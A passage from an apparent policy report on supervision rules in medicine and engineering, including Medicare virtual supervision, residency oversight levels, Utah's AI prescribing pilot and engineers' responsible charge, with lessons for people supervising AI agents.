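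The required level of supervision can change partway through a treatment. In 2011, CMS began requiring direct supervision only at the start of certain long, nonsurgical treatments. The supervisor could then decide that general supervision was enough. This puts the supervisor's time when trouble is most likely, much as the anesthesia rule does with induction and emergence.

### The limit that came with the building

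A physician who must be in the room can normally supervise one procedure at a time. A physician who must be in the suite can supervise as many patients as it can hold, perhaps six in a small clinic or 20 in a large infusion center. General supervision has no physical limit, although each additional site adds staff to train and equipment to maintain.

The office-suite requirement was a crude cap because it depended on the floor plan, not on how sick the patients were or how often the staff needed help. But it guaranteed that five clinics open at the same time needed five supervisors.

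CMS sets a numerical limit on supervision in at least one place. The eCFR's *§ 410.33 Independent diagnostic testing facility* covers businesses that perform scans and other tests outside hospitals and doctors' offices. It allows a physician to provide general supervision to at most three of their sites, including mobile units. A facility that breaks this limit can lose its right to bill Medicare altogether, not just the fee for one test.

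A stated limit is most useful for general supervision, because nothing physical stops a physician from supervising four sites or forty. But the number of sites is a poor measure of work, since a site with one ultrasound machine counts the same as a site with ten scanners.

For tests that need direct supervision, the same regulation lets a physician oversee several at once and sets no maximum. The facility must instead keep records showing that it has enough physicians during all its opening hours, but the regulation doesn't define "enough".

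### How video came to count as presence

Medicare had begun to relax its rule on where a direct supervisor must be in hospitals before the pandemic. From 2011, the supervisor of most outpatient services had to be immediately available but no longer had to stay within a set boundary such as the hospital campus. The older rule still applied in doctors' offices.

COVID-19 made that rule hard to follow. CMS explained in the Federal Register (2020) that patients could lose access to injected drugs if the physician who normally supervised the injections had to isolate. If the patient was isolating, the physician would have had to go to the patient's home with the nurse, and both would have needed protective equipment. CMS therefore let physicians supervise by live audio and video when this would reduce the risk of infection. It also said that remote supervision would still be inappropriate in many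 cases, and asked the public whether the policy needed guardrails.

Under the emergency rule, a physician could also contract with a home health agency, an infusion company or an ambulance service and supervise its nurses by video as they treated patients at home. CMS presented this as a way to use additional staff during a crisis, but it also allowed one physician to supervise nurses in several homes at once.

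CMS extended the exception repeatedly. In November 2024 it continued video supervision through the end of 2025 and made it permanent for a limited group of services, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Virtual Direct Supervision Extension and Rule Changes*. The 2026 fee schedule rule, published on October 31, 2025, made it permanent for most other services. The proposed rule covered more than 2,000 services, according to DecisionHealth's *CMS expands direct supervision, ends facility limits for specific codes* (2025).

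### The 2026 terms

Since January 1, 2026, the presence required for direct supervision "may include virtual presence" through live audio and video. A telephone call without video doesn't count. The change covers four groups of services:

- diagnostic tests
- "incident to" services, which staff provide as part of a physician's treatment of a patient
- lung rehabilitation
- heart rehabilitation

A companion rule made the same change for diagnostic tests in hospital outpatient departments, according to Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Virtual Direct Supervision of Level 2 Diagnostic Tests Permanent*. Level 2 tests are those that need direct supervision. Personal supervision still requires the supervisor to be in the room.

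CMS still requires a supervisor in an office to be in the suite for procedures with a "global surgery indicator" of 010 or 090 in the fee schedule. These codes mark minor operations with a ten-day recovery period and major ones with a 90-day period, during which Medicare's payment for the operation also covers routine follow-up. CMS wanted to preserve the supervisor's ability "to intervene if complications arise", particularly where a patient's condition can change quickly (quoted in Garfunkel Wild's *COVID Flexibilities for Direct Supervision Become Permanent*, 2026).

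The surgery codes are a convenient way to draw that line, since every claim already has one, but they are a less precise measure of danger. An allergy shot isn't surgery, but it can occasionally cause a reaction that closes the patient's throat within minutes. Many allergy services now qualify for video supervision. *Virtual direct supervision permanent for Medicare* (2026), from the allergists' professional college, ACAAI, calls this good news for allergy practices. A physician on a screen can tell the nurse to give epinephrine but can't give it, so safety depends more on the skill of the person in the room.

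A supervisor doesn't have to watch, either. ICD10monitor's *2026 Proposed Physician Fee Schedule*, written for medical billing staff, explained that a supervisor with a smartphone qualified under the temporary rules without making any video calls. Likewise, a physician in the suite could spend the whole day behind a closed door, though staff could at least knock to find out whether the physician was free.

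### Objections and evidence

The change had overwhelming support, according to Garfunkel Wild. The American Medical Association, whose members can now supervise from home, says in *Medicare telehealth policies advance in 2026 final rule* that it had lobbied for the change for six years.

Some commenters objected that video supervision could hide who had treated the patient. The concern comes from how Medicare prices incident-to services, as Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for ‘Incident to’ Medicare Billing* (2026) describes. Medicare pays 85% of the physician's rate when a physician assistant or nurse practitioner bills for a visit, but 100% if the visit qualifies as incident to a physician's care. A visit qualifies only if the physician has already seen the patient for the same problem and directly supervises the visit. CMS acknowledged the objection but concluded that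 flexibility and access "outweigh potential attribution issues".

The strongest criticism came earlier, from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. In its comments on the 2022 fee schedule, MedPAC (2021) supported a temporary extension but had two concerns about making it permanent without evidence on safety, quality and spending. The first was that a physician who is elsewhere can't physically help during a complex procedure. The second was that video could let one physician supervise many people at several locations at once, which would make it hard to respond to urgent problems and would let the physician bill for more services in a day.

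Practices have a financial incentive to bill a physician assistant's visits as incident to the physician's care. Suppose an assistant sees 20 patients a day, and Medicare's full rate is $100 a visit. If every visit qualifies, the practice earns $300 a day more than if the assistant billed directly. With ten assistants at five clinics, it earns $3,000 a day more. Under the old rule it needed a supervisor in each clinic to collect that money, and now it may need only one for all five.

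MedPAC asked CMS to study the effects during the temporary extension. Four years later, MedPAC's (2025) comment letter on the 2026 proposal listed 11 topics, none of them virtual supervision. That omission doesn't show that MedPAC's concerns had been answered.

According to the law firms' reports, CMS based the permanent rule on access and professional judgment and cited no measured effect on patients. Six years of use without an obvious scandal is only slight reassurance, because a slow response to an injection reaction in one clinic would look like bad luck, and few people would connect it with how many other clinics the physician was covering. Research is also harder because incident-to claims are billed as the physician's work, so claims data alone would be a poor guide to who treated the patient, let alone where the supervisor was.

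A useful study would compare complications after the same service when the supervisor is on site and when the supervisor is on video. It would also record how many other patients the supervisor was covering, because otherwise a finding that video is safe might apply only to physicians who supervise one clinic at a time.

### What happens when one physician covers more clinics

Video supervision lets a rural clinic give injections on days when its only doctor is in another town. A physician watching a patient on camera may also notice more than a physician at the far end of a large suite. The video itself is less of a danger than the number of places it lets one supervisor cover.

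The collision formula from anesthesia shows how this grows. Suppose each clinic treats six patients at once, and each patient needs the physician 1% of the time, or about five minutes in an eight-hour day. The table shows how long each day two or more patients would need the same physician at once:

| Clinics | Patients at once | With a physician in each clinic | With one physician on video for all |
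|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.7 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 60 | 7 minutes | 58 minutes |

Going from one clinic to ten multiplies the collisions by about ten if each clinic has its own physician, and by about 80 if they all share a single physician. Nearly an hour of collisions would be acceptable only if the calls could wait.

A clinic group could avoid most of this by having several physicians cover all its clinics together, as anesthesiologists do when they share their rooms. Video can therefore make supervision more reliable than physical presence if the group doesn't use it to cut the number of supervisors, though the 2026 definition doesn't prohibit such cuts.

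### No rule on several sites at once

The federal definition for doctors' offices neither permits nor forbids one physician to supervise several sites by video at the same time. MedPAC had described this possibility in 2021, before CMS wrote the 2026 rule. CMS let supervisors decide case by case how to supervise.

The words "immediately available" might still impose some limit. A physician helping with an emergency in one clinic is not immediately available to another, and Medicare could refuse to pay for services in the second clinic during that time. But to prove that the physician was unavailable, an auditor would need to know minute by minute which services the physician was supervising. Section 410.32 doesn't require supervisors to count overlapping services, although anesthesiologists have to count theirs.

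Medicare's limit of three independent testing sites per physician mentions only general supervision, so a physician who provides direct supervision by video to five sites could argue that it doesn't apply. But it would be odd if a physician could escape the limit by promising closer supervision, and CMS could reasonably answer that direct supervision includes all the duties of general supervision. The limit dates from a time when distance alone kept a physician from directly supervising several sites at once.

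State limits on physician assistants can fill part of the gap. California's limit of eight physician assistants per physician still applies when the physician supervises by video, however many clinics those assistants work in. But it doesn't cover the nurses and medical assistants who give many of the injections.

Like a physician who supervises by video, a person who supervises AI agents doesn't have to share an office suite with them, so a law that only required the supervisor to be "available" would not indirectly limit how many agents they could take on. The law would need either to set a maximum or to require documentation, like that required of the testing facilities, that there are enough supervisors for all the hours the agents run. The documentation would be more useful if it showed how many agents each supervisor was covering at any moment and how long the agents waited for an answer.

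## Supervision that loosens with proven competence: medical residents and an AI prescriber

Medicare sets a supervision level for each service, whoever performs it. Teaching hospitals set the level for each resident, a doctor who has finished medical school and is learning a specialty, and relax it as the resident proves competent. Their accreditor also limits how many patients each resident may have. In October 2026, Utah began a similar staged arrangement for an AI system that prescribes acne treatments.

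### Three levels of supervision

In its current rules for internal medicine, ACGME (2026), the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, requires American residency programs to use three levels:

- **Direct supervision:** The supervising physician is with the resident for the key parts of the patient's care, or monitors it live from elsewhere.
- **Indirect supervision:** The physician isn't watching but is immediately available to give advice, and can supervise directly if necessary.
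- **Oversight:** The physician reviews the resident's work afterwards and gives feedback.

First-year residents must start under direct supervision. Even after they progress to indirect supervision on a hospital ward, a supervising physician must be able to come to them immediately.

The program director, who runs the residency, and the faculty decide how much independence each resident gets. Faculty members must watch residents at work and evaluate them in writing at the end of each rotation (a period on one ward or service), or every three months during longer rotations. Colleagues, patients and others also evaluate them. At least twice a year, a committee with at least three faculty members reviews these evaluations and compares each resident with the Milestones, which describe the skills residents should show as they progress. The committee advises the program director, who makes the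 final decision on promotion.

A resident's level of supervision can still vary from patient to patient. A resident who treats pneumonia on their own may need the attending physician, the fully qualified doctor responsible for the patient, at the bedside for a rarer illness. Each program must define when a supervisor has to be physically present and when a resident has to contact one.

ACGME's supervision rules set no minimum number of cases or maximum number of mistakes for a resident to move up. The decision depends on the judgment of people who have worked with the resident, and the rules require supervision assignments long enough for faculty to form that judgment. Standards can therefore differ between programs, and faculty who are short of time have a reason to trust a resident too early. In September, ACGME (2026) proposed a revision of its rules for all specialties, to take effect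 in July 2028. The revision would keep the three levels but require each program to have a policy defining how it assesses readiness for independence.

### Limits on patients

The internal medicine rules also limit the number of patients on hospital wards. A second- or third-year resident often supervises first-year residents and has a separate limit:

| | First-year resident | Resident supervising one first-year | Resident supervising two or more |
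|---|---|---|---|
| New patients per admitting day | 5, plus 2 transfers | No separate limit | 10, plus 4 transfers |
| New patients in 48 hours | 8 | No separate limit | 16 |
| Ongoing patients | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Transfers are patients who come from another medical service in the same hospital. The limits for first-year residents already appeared in ACGME (2013), and ACGME (2016) had the same limits on new patients for supervising residents.

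The limits in the last column are twice those in the first, so a supervising resident can cover two first-year residents with full workloads. Adding a third doesn't raise the limit, because it applies to the total number of patients. Three first-year residents sharing 20 patients would average fewer than seven each. By contrast, a physician who takes on another physician assistant also becomes responsible for all of that assistant's patients.

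The ward rules set no such number for attending physicians. But in outpatient clinics, a faculty member may supervise at most four residents or other learners at a time, and may not have other patients while supervising more than two. State limits on physician assistants generally don't depend on how many patients the supervisor is also treating. The clinic ratio is less strict than the ward limits because ACGME lets programs use other approaches if they achieve the required outcomes.

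### How the limit and the level work together

Suppose a resident directly supervises two first-year residents with ten patients each and spends 15 minutes a day on each patient, or five hours in total. Once both first-year residents have earned indirect supervision, a five-minute discussion of each patient might be enough, for a total of an hour and 40 minutes. The limit is still 20 patients, so the hospital can't fill the saved time with more patients, and the supervisor has time to spare when a patient suddenly gets worse.

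Neither rule would do this alone. With only a limit on patient numbers, a supervisor could have 20 patients and check none of the work. If the only rule were a required level of supervision, a hospital could give the supervisor 60 patients and trust that the checks would still happen. If AI agents performed well, a company would be tempted to assign more of them to each supervisor, which would use up the time saved.

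Some first-year residents will struggle before they reach the limit. At MUSC, a South Carolina teaching hospital, the supervising resident is to notify the chief resident when a first-year resident has five new patients, or whenever the workload becomes overwhelming (*Admissions and Patient Load*, 2024). The chief resident then helps decide who takes further admissions.

### When closer supervision makes no measurable difference

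Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomized trial in which attending physicians spent more time with residents on ward rounds. The extra direct supervision did not significantly reduce medical errors, according to *Doctors-in-training support strategy from incident report point of view*. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison in which supervisors choose which cases to attend. But the trial compared more supervision with the usual amount, so it doesn't show that hospitals could safely remove supervision. The extra supervision may also have had a benefit too small for the trial to detect.

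In *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure*, a Los Angeles hospital split teams of five trainees per attending physician into teams with three and two. Doctors on the smaller teams thought the teaching was better and that they had more time for patients. Deaths, readmissions and length of stay did not differ, but the smaller teams treated only 184 patients. A 3% death rate would mean five or six deaths, far too few to detect a modest improvement in mortality.

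The largest of these comparisons, *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026), followed patients at 77 hospitals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Residents performed 11,365 of the operations. A consultant, a fully qualified specialist, was in the operating room for 8,309 of them and absent for 3,056. The table shows outcomes within four months. A hazard ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common when the consultant was absent, after adjusting for differences between patients.

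| Outcome | Consultant present | Consultant absent | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.9% | 11.5% | 1.01 (0.88 to 1.16) |
| Another operation | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.84) |
| Acute kidney injury | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.57) |
| Chest infection | 11.2% | 6.7% | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.86) |
| Heart attack | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.55 (0.31 to 0.98) |

The risk of kidney injury was more than twice as high with a consultant in the room, probably because consultants stayed for the patients they were worried about and left residents to operate alone on the others. Patients in the supervised group were more likely to have kidney failure already (9.3% compared with 6.1%) and to be in the second-worst of five categories of general health (15.8% compared with 11.1%).

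Goh and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, but a consultant can also see frailty that the records don't show. The type of operation was missing for 13.9% of supervised cases and only 0.2% of unsupervised ones, and the analysis used only patients with complete data. The death rates were similar, but the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.16, would mean almost 20 additional deaths per 1,000 patients without a consultant in the room.

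Patients did not appear to suffer when consultants left residents to operate alone on cases the consultants had judged suitable. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't show that all residents can operate without supervision. They also say the results support the safety of the British training system, which is reasonable if that system includes the consultant's decision about when to leave.

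That may be why these results differ from those in anesthesia, where patients had more complications when the anesthesiologist covered more rooms. An anesthesiologist with four rooms is often away from a patient because of the schedule, however difficult the case is. A consultant who leaves a capable resident with a straightforward fracture has judged both the resident and the case. Supervisors of AI agents should likewise loosen their checks because an agent has proved reliable at a task, not because they have run out of time.

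Hospitals also have reason to loosen supervision because residents need practice making decisions alone, which they will soon have to do. An AI agent doesn't need to work unsupervised to become competent, so the main benefit of letting it do so is saving time and money.

### Utah's AI prescriber

Utah's pilot lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face, and the app selects from preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, not pills, and doesn't cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

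Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives more detail from the company:

| Stage | Physician review | Minimum length |
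|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

The accounts differ on how often the later reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and, like Bruce, weekly reviews in the third. The difference matters because a monthly review could leave a recurring mistake undiscovered for weeks.

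The first stage resembles direct supervision of a resident, and the later ones resemble oversight. Unlike ACGME's supervision rules, the pilot sets a numerical standard for moving to the next stage. Leib reports that the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and that the state must approve each move in writing.

Meeting this standard is limited evidence of safety. If a drug seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in the first 100. After 500 patients without serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. A system that agreed with physicians 95% of the time would give about 20 of the next 400 patients a prescription that a physician would have changed. For a skin cream, the usual result might be irritation or a wasted month, but the standard would be far too low for a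 drug that could kill someone if prescribed wrongly. Nolla had reported more than 96% agreement before the pilot, so it had good reason to expect to pass.

Sampling is even weaker at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. Each wrong one has a 90% chance of being left out of a 10% sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it won't find a treatment that doesn't work.

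Nolla's chief medical adviser is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The company therefore helps produce the evidence the state uses to decide whether to loosen supervision. Residency programs have a similar conflict of interest, since the hospital that trains the residents also depends on their work.

The pilot has adopted the levels of residency training but not its limits on workload. Neither Leib nor ASCO AI in Oncology mentions a limit on how many cases each physician may review. If the app issued 20,000 prescriptions a month, one physician could be responsible for reviewing an entire 10% sample, or 2,000 prescriptions.

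Utah had already used similar stages for an AI system from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). When the system starts deciding alone, one of Doctronic's physicians will still be listed as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026).

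### What a model update should do to earned permission

A resident's abilities change gradually, so a supervisor who trusted a resident last month can usually still do so. But a company can replace an AI model overnight, and the new version may fail in cases that the old one handled well. The published accounts of the Nolla pilot include conditions for moving to looser supervision, but none for moving back, and they don't cover what happens if the company changes its model.

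Sending every new version back to the first stage would be the safest rule, but the first two stages take at least 12 weeks. A company that updated its model every 13 weeks would spend at most one week in the third stage before starting again. It might then delay updates, including those that fix dangerous mistakes. Letting permission carry over automatically would be worse, because a company could earn it with a reliable model and then switch to a cheaper one.

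ACGME's rule on transfers suggests a compromise. When a resident moves to another program, the new program must obtain the old one's Milestones evaluations. The new faculty can draw on these evaluations, but they still decide how much independence to give the resident. A regulator could likewise accept the old model's record as evidence while requiring new evidence about the updated one.

That evidence is easier to collect for software than for a resident, because a company can run the new model on cases that physicians have already judged. Suppose the new version matches the physicians' decisions in 485 of 500 past cases. Physicians could examine the 15 differences in an afternoon. If none were harmful, the new version could return briefly to the second stage. If several were, it would start again from the first.

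The company would have to keep these test cases out of the model's training, or the results would look better than they should. Past cases also can't show how the model handles a situation that has never come up, so physicians would still need to review some new cases.

The permission should name the exact version of the model, its instructions, and the treatments it can choose from, since a change to any of them can alter what it prescribes. This is especially important if the company rents its model from a supplier that can update it without asking. Utah could put this requirement in its agreements with companies. Its agreement with Doctronic, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), already incorporates the company's safety protocol.

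Updates also affect how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose someone oversees 20 agents that run on the same model and spends five minutes a day checking a sample of each agent's work, or 100 minutes in total. If an update requires the supervisor to go back to approving everything, at 40 minutes per agent, the work would take more than 13 hours a day. A cap based on the lighter workload would be too high from the day of the update. The company would need to add supervisors, pause some agents or update only a few at a time.

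## Engineering: control of the work instead of a number

Residency programs limit how many patients a supervising resident covers and specify how closely the resident must watch. American engineering has no numerical limit and relies instead on responsible charge, which means the engineer's direct control and personal supervision of the work.

### What a seal certifies

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards of the US states and territories, writes model rules for those boards to adopt, though a state's own rules can differ. Its *Model Rules* (2022) require engineers to sign, date and seal final plans, calculations and reports that go to a client or public agency. A seal is a stamp or digital image that identifies a licensed engineer.

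The seal certifies that the engineer either did the work or had responsible charge of it. An engineer who claims responsible charge must meet four conditions and document them:

1. The client requested the work from the engineer or from someone in the engineer's firm.
2. The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and contributed to them before they were finished.
3. The engineer reviewed the final version.
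4. The engineer "has the authority to, and does, make any necessary and appropriate changes".

The conditions are the same for remote and local work, so they don't create the indirect limit that Medicare's office-suite rule once put on physicians.

On a large project, several engineers share responsibility. One engineer may coordinate a whole building, but the engineer responsible for each technical part must seal that part. Nobody may seal work outside their own competence, even if they supervised it closely.

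The model rules also distinguish engineering from drafting. An engineer who takes over a colleague's unfinished design must redo the calculations and the research into building codes before sealing the plans, but doesn't have to redraw them if they accurately reflect the new work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) describes the engineer in responsible charge as active "from conception to completion". The engineer must personally make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. A motion in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would similarly define a seal as showing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document".

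### North Carolina: from employing the worker to knowing the work

Until 2024, an engineer in North Carolina could have responsible charge only of work done by their own employees. The old rule also required the engineer or an employee to handle all client contact, control the finances and oversee staff training, which had more to do with running a firm than with safe design.

According to Tripp, in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, the state's licensing board removed the word "employee" from its rule on responsible charge, effective May 1, 2024. An engineer may now seal work by a subcontractor, but must have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work". This means reviewing the work both in progress and at the end, with the authority to change, reject or approve it. The engineer must also know the project's requirements and limits, be able to answer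 detailed questions about the decisions, and accept full responsibility.

Suppose an engineer hires a freelancer to design the footings of a warehouse. Under the old rule, the engineer could not seal the design, however closely they had supervised the work. Under the new rule, they can if they directed the work and can explain why the footings are that size. The new rule is stricter for an engineer who barely looks at an employee's design. Tripp, the board's lawyer, writes that hiring employees without adequately supervising them no longer satisfies the rule.

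The change matters for AI because an AI system is not an employee. A test based on employment would exclude its work unless the system were treated as an employee, but a test based on knowledge and control can apply to a design from any source.

Tripp also recommends ten questions that a former board member wrote for engineers to ask themselves. Some already fit AI, such as whether the engineer set the design criteria and knows the worker's capabilities and methods, but others would need adapting, such as whether the engineer trained the person who did the work. The closest question to a workload limit is whether the engineer spent "sufficient time during work performance to understand the details".

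### New Jersey: records and inadequate supervision

North Carolina requires the engineer to prove responsible charge, including by keeping calculations, drawings and other records. New Jersey has a similar duty and also defines what counts as failing to meet it. Under *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*, an engineer must provide "regular and effective supervision" by personally directing subordinates and controlling the quality of their work, and must keep enough records to show that they did so.

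Supervision is inadequate if the engineer does any of the following:

- fails to inspect or review subordinates' work personally where necessary
- gives plans a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" instead of directing the work and controlling its quality
- is not reasonably available for consultation or inspection where the circumstances require it

A useful file might contain the engineer's original design criteria, dated comments on early drawings, and a note explaining why the engineer chose one foundation over another. A signature on the last page would show only that the engineer had seen that page. This test of control is stricter than the physician supervision laws that require only a signed agreement.

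The New Jersey rule leaves to judgment when a personal review is necessary and how long a review must take to be more than cursory. An engineer could also argue that the rule doesn't cover software, because it refers to "subordinates" and software is a tool. That would be a poor defense of a bad design, because the engineer would be claiming to have done the work personally.

### Why reviewing finished drawings is not enough

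A drawing shows the size of a beam but not necessarily the load the designer assumed, the soil data used or the alternatives rejected. A reviewer can find a missing dimension and still miss a wrong assumption that makes the design unsafe. NSPE therefore holds that an engineer who only reviews documents after they are prepared, without taking part in the design, is not in responsible charge.

NSPE's ethics board applied this to an engineer whose firm drew up plans to repair a public agency's underground utility lines. The agency's staff had examined the lines and chosen a repair method for each segment. The engineer was qualified to design the repairs, supervised the drafting and reviewed the drawings. The agency asked the engineer to seal the plans, and the board concluded that doing so would be unethical.

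The engineer had made none of the design decisions and did not have the data on the condition of the lines. By reviewing the drawings, the engineer could therefore confirm only that they matched the agency's instructions, not that the instructions were right. The board thought it more appropriate for the agency's own engineers to seal the plans. Someone who carefully reads an AI agent's output without seeing the information it used has the same problem as the engineer.

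The Wisconsin Administrative Code is less strict. It lets an engineer submit plans that another registered professional prepared, along with a description of the submitting engineer's own work and a statement that the plans comply with building codes. Because an AI system has no license, a reviewer who relied on this exception for its work would be submitting a design that no registered professional had prepared.

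### Can an engineer be in charge of work an AI drafted?

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five ethics cases that NSPE (2025) announced in September, suggests the answer is yes. The mentor who used to review an environmental engineer's reports had retired. The engineer used AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination, and used an AI drafting tool they had never tried to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

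The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with professional journals. The ethics board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. The board still criticized the engineer for giving the client's private information to the AI system without permission and for leaving out necessary citations.

The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that some dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board ruled that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge. It said AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

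It is less clear what the engineer should have done about the plans. A thorough final check would probably have caught the missing safety features, but under NSPE's definition, checking a finished design is not enough. The ethics board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, question the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it and finding that it meets professional standards.

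An intern might take two weeks over a design, giving the engineer many chances to step in, while an AI system might finish in ten minutes, before the engineer has asked any questions. To stay involved, the engineer could divide the task into stages, approving the assumed loads before the AI chooses a layout and the layout before it sizes the beams. This would give up some of the speed, but it would let the engineer catch a wrong assumption before the rest of the design depended on it.

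The board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they use AI unless the contract requires it, but advised them to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

### What the licensing bodies require

Licensing bodies have mostly extended their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that current law was adequate and a new opinion unnecessary. It warned engineers not to use AI on projects where they lack established competence. This limit is important because AI can produce a plausible bridge design for someone who has never designed a bridge.

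NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, includes the full text. Under the statement, engineers remain responsible for decisions and must independently check AI output before using it. They should also be able to verify the results from clear records of the methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho board told engineers that the statement was not part of Idaho law but might help them understand emerging expectations. In Canada, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI.

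*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) is the most demanding guidance. Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the AI system, use only data that a licensee has verified, and keep records of inputs, methods and checks. They must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

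That last requirement is strict, though it doesn't require engineers to repeat every task. Suppose an AI system compares 5,000 roof trusses and recommends the lightest safe one. An engineer could check the chosen truss with ordinary structural software but could not realistically repeat the whole search. The engineer can therefore comply if "the output" means the chosen truss, but probably not if it also includes the finding that no lighter truss was safe. The first reading makes more sense for public safety, because a truss that is slightly too heavy wastes steel without endangering anyone.

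The data requirement would be harder to meet with an AI agent. An agent that looked up soil conditions on its own and used them in a foundation design would be relying on data that no engineer had verified. The engineer would have to supply the data or check it before the agent used it.

Taken together, the guidance allows an engineer to take responsible charge of AI-drafted work under conditions similar to those for unlicensed human drafters. In Nebraska, an engineer may use such a drafter's work only with full professional knowledge of it and control over it, according to the Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *The Nebraska Professional* (2025). The conditions for AI-drafted work are a much better fit for a system that works in steps the engineer directs than for one that takes a client's request and returns a finished building design.

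### What is gained and lost without a number

The responsible charge standard has stayed in use through several changes in technology. In 1990, NSPE's ethics board used it to decide that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design software, and the AI case relies on the same principle. The standard applies to a team of two or 200, and a firm can't avoid it by changing workers' job titles. Naming more supervisors doesn't satisfy it unless they know and control the work.

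The main weakness of requiring control of the work instead of setting a number is that an engineer can't be sure in advance how much work is too much. In a 1986 case described by NSPE, a chief engineer had too many projects to check every design in detail but sealed them because he trusted his staff. The ethics board called this unethical. Many engineers objected that the ruling conflicted with normal practice, and in 1990 the board modified it to allow an engineer to seal plans after checking them "in some detail", but nobody defined how much detail that was.

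The board explained that its code should reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard. That is reasonable, but it means the standard can loosen as practice does. If most engineers came to approve AI designs after a quick look, they could argue that the code should reflect that practice too. Legislatures have also loosened numerical limits, as they did for physician assistants, but they had to change the law openly to do it.

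If an engineer needs two hours to properly direct and review a small design, the engineer can be in responsible charge of 20 designs in a 40-hour week. If AI agents produce 100 designs that week, the engineer has 24 minutes for each. The standard implies that this is too many, but no rule sets a maximum, and a competitor may claim that 24 minutes is enough.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether an engineer was in responsible charge. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification*, a building manager had followed the design of a complex piece of equipment and knew who had done each part. She did not know that the engineer named on the state approval form had any part in the project until the form appeared. That engineer's firm specialized in electrical work, but the equipment also had mechanical systems and needed structural analysis. The ethics board agreed that she had reason for concern,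 but could not tell whether the engineer had been in responsible charge, because he or she might have worked on the design with the manufacturer without the manager's knowledge. The board advised her to contact the engineer and the manufacturer, and said a complaint to the licensing board might then be necessary.

Counting people and drawings at an engineering firm would not show an inspector whether an engineer had controlled the work, whereas a nurse in Victoria can check whether a ward meets its required ratio by counting nurses and patients. Boards can discipline engineers for plan stamping, which means sealing work they did not control, but someone may already have built from the plans before a board acts.

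AI systems could make inspection easier if they recorded when the engineer set the criteria, what the engineer changed and how long the engineer had each design open. These records would not prove that the engineer reviewed a design, since it could be open while the engineer was away. But North Carolina already expects engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions, so an inspector could also pick three sealed designs at random and ask the engineer to explain them.

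## Supervision on paper: plan stamping, absent medical directors and how regulators respond

Supervision is nominal when it exists in a contract, signature or register but nobody carries it out. An engineer's seal looks the same on a drawing whether the engineer spent a week on the design or never opened the file, and a physician's name on a clinic's paperwork doesn't show whether the physician supervised the care. Licensing laws create a market for nominal supervision because a business that needs a licensed person's name to get a building permit or order a prescription drug will pay for the name. It has less reason to pay for scrutiny, which takes time and may lead to a redesign or a canceled treatment.

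Suppose a drafting firm needs seals on 100 house plans a year. One engineer charges $1,000 to direct and review each design, and another charges $200 to seal it unread. The firm saves $80,000 a year by choosing the second. Its customers get a sealed plan either way, and most of the houses will be fine because most of the designs were sound. The missing review matters only for the few designs with a serious mistake, which may go unnoticed until something leaks or cracks.

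### Engineers who lend their seals

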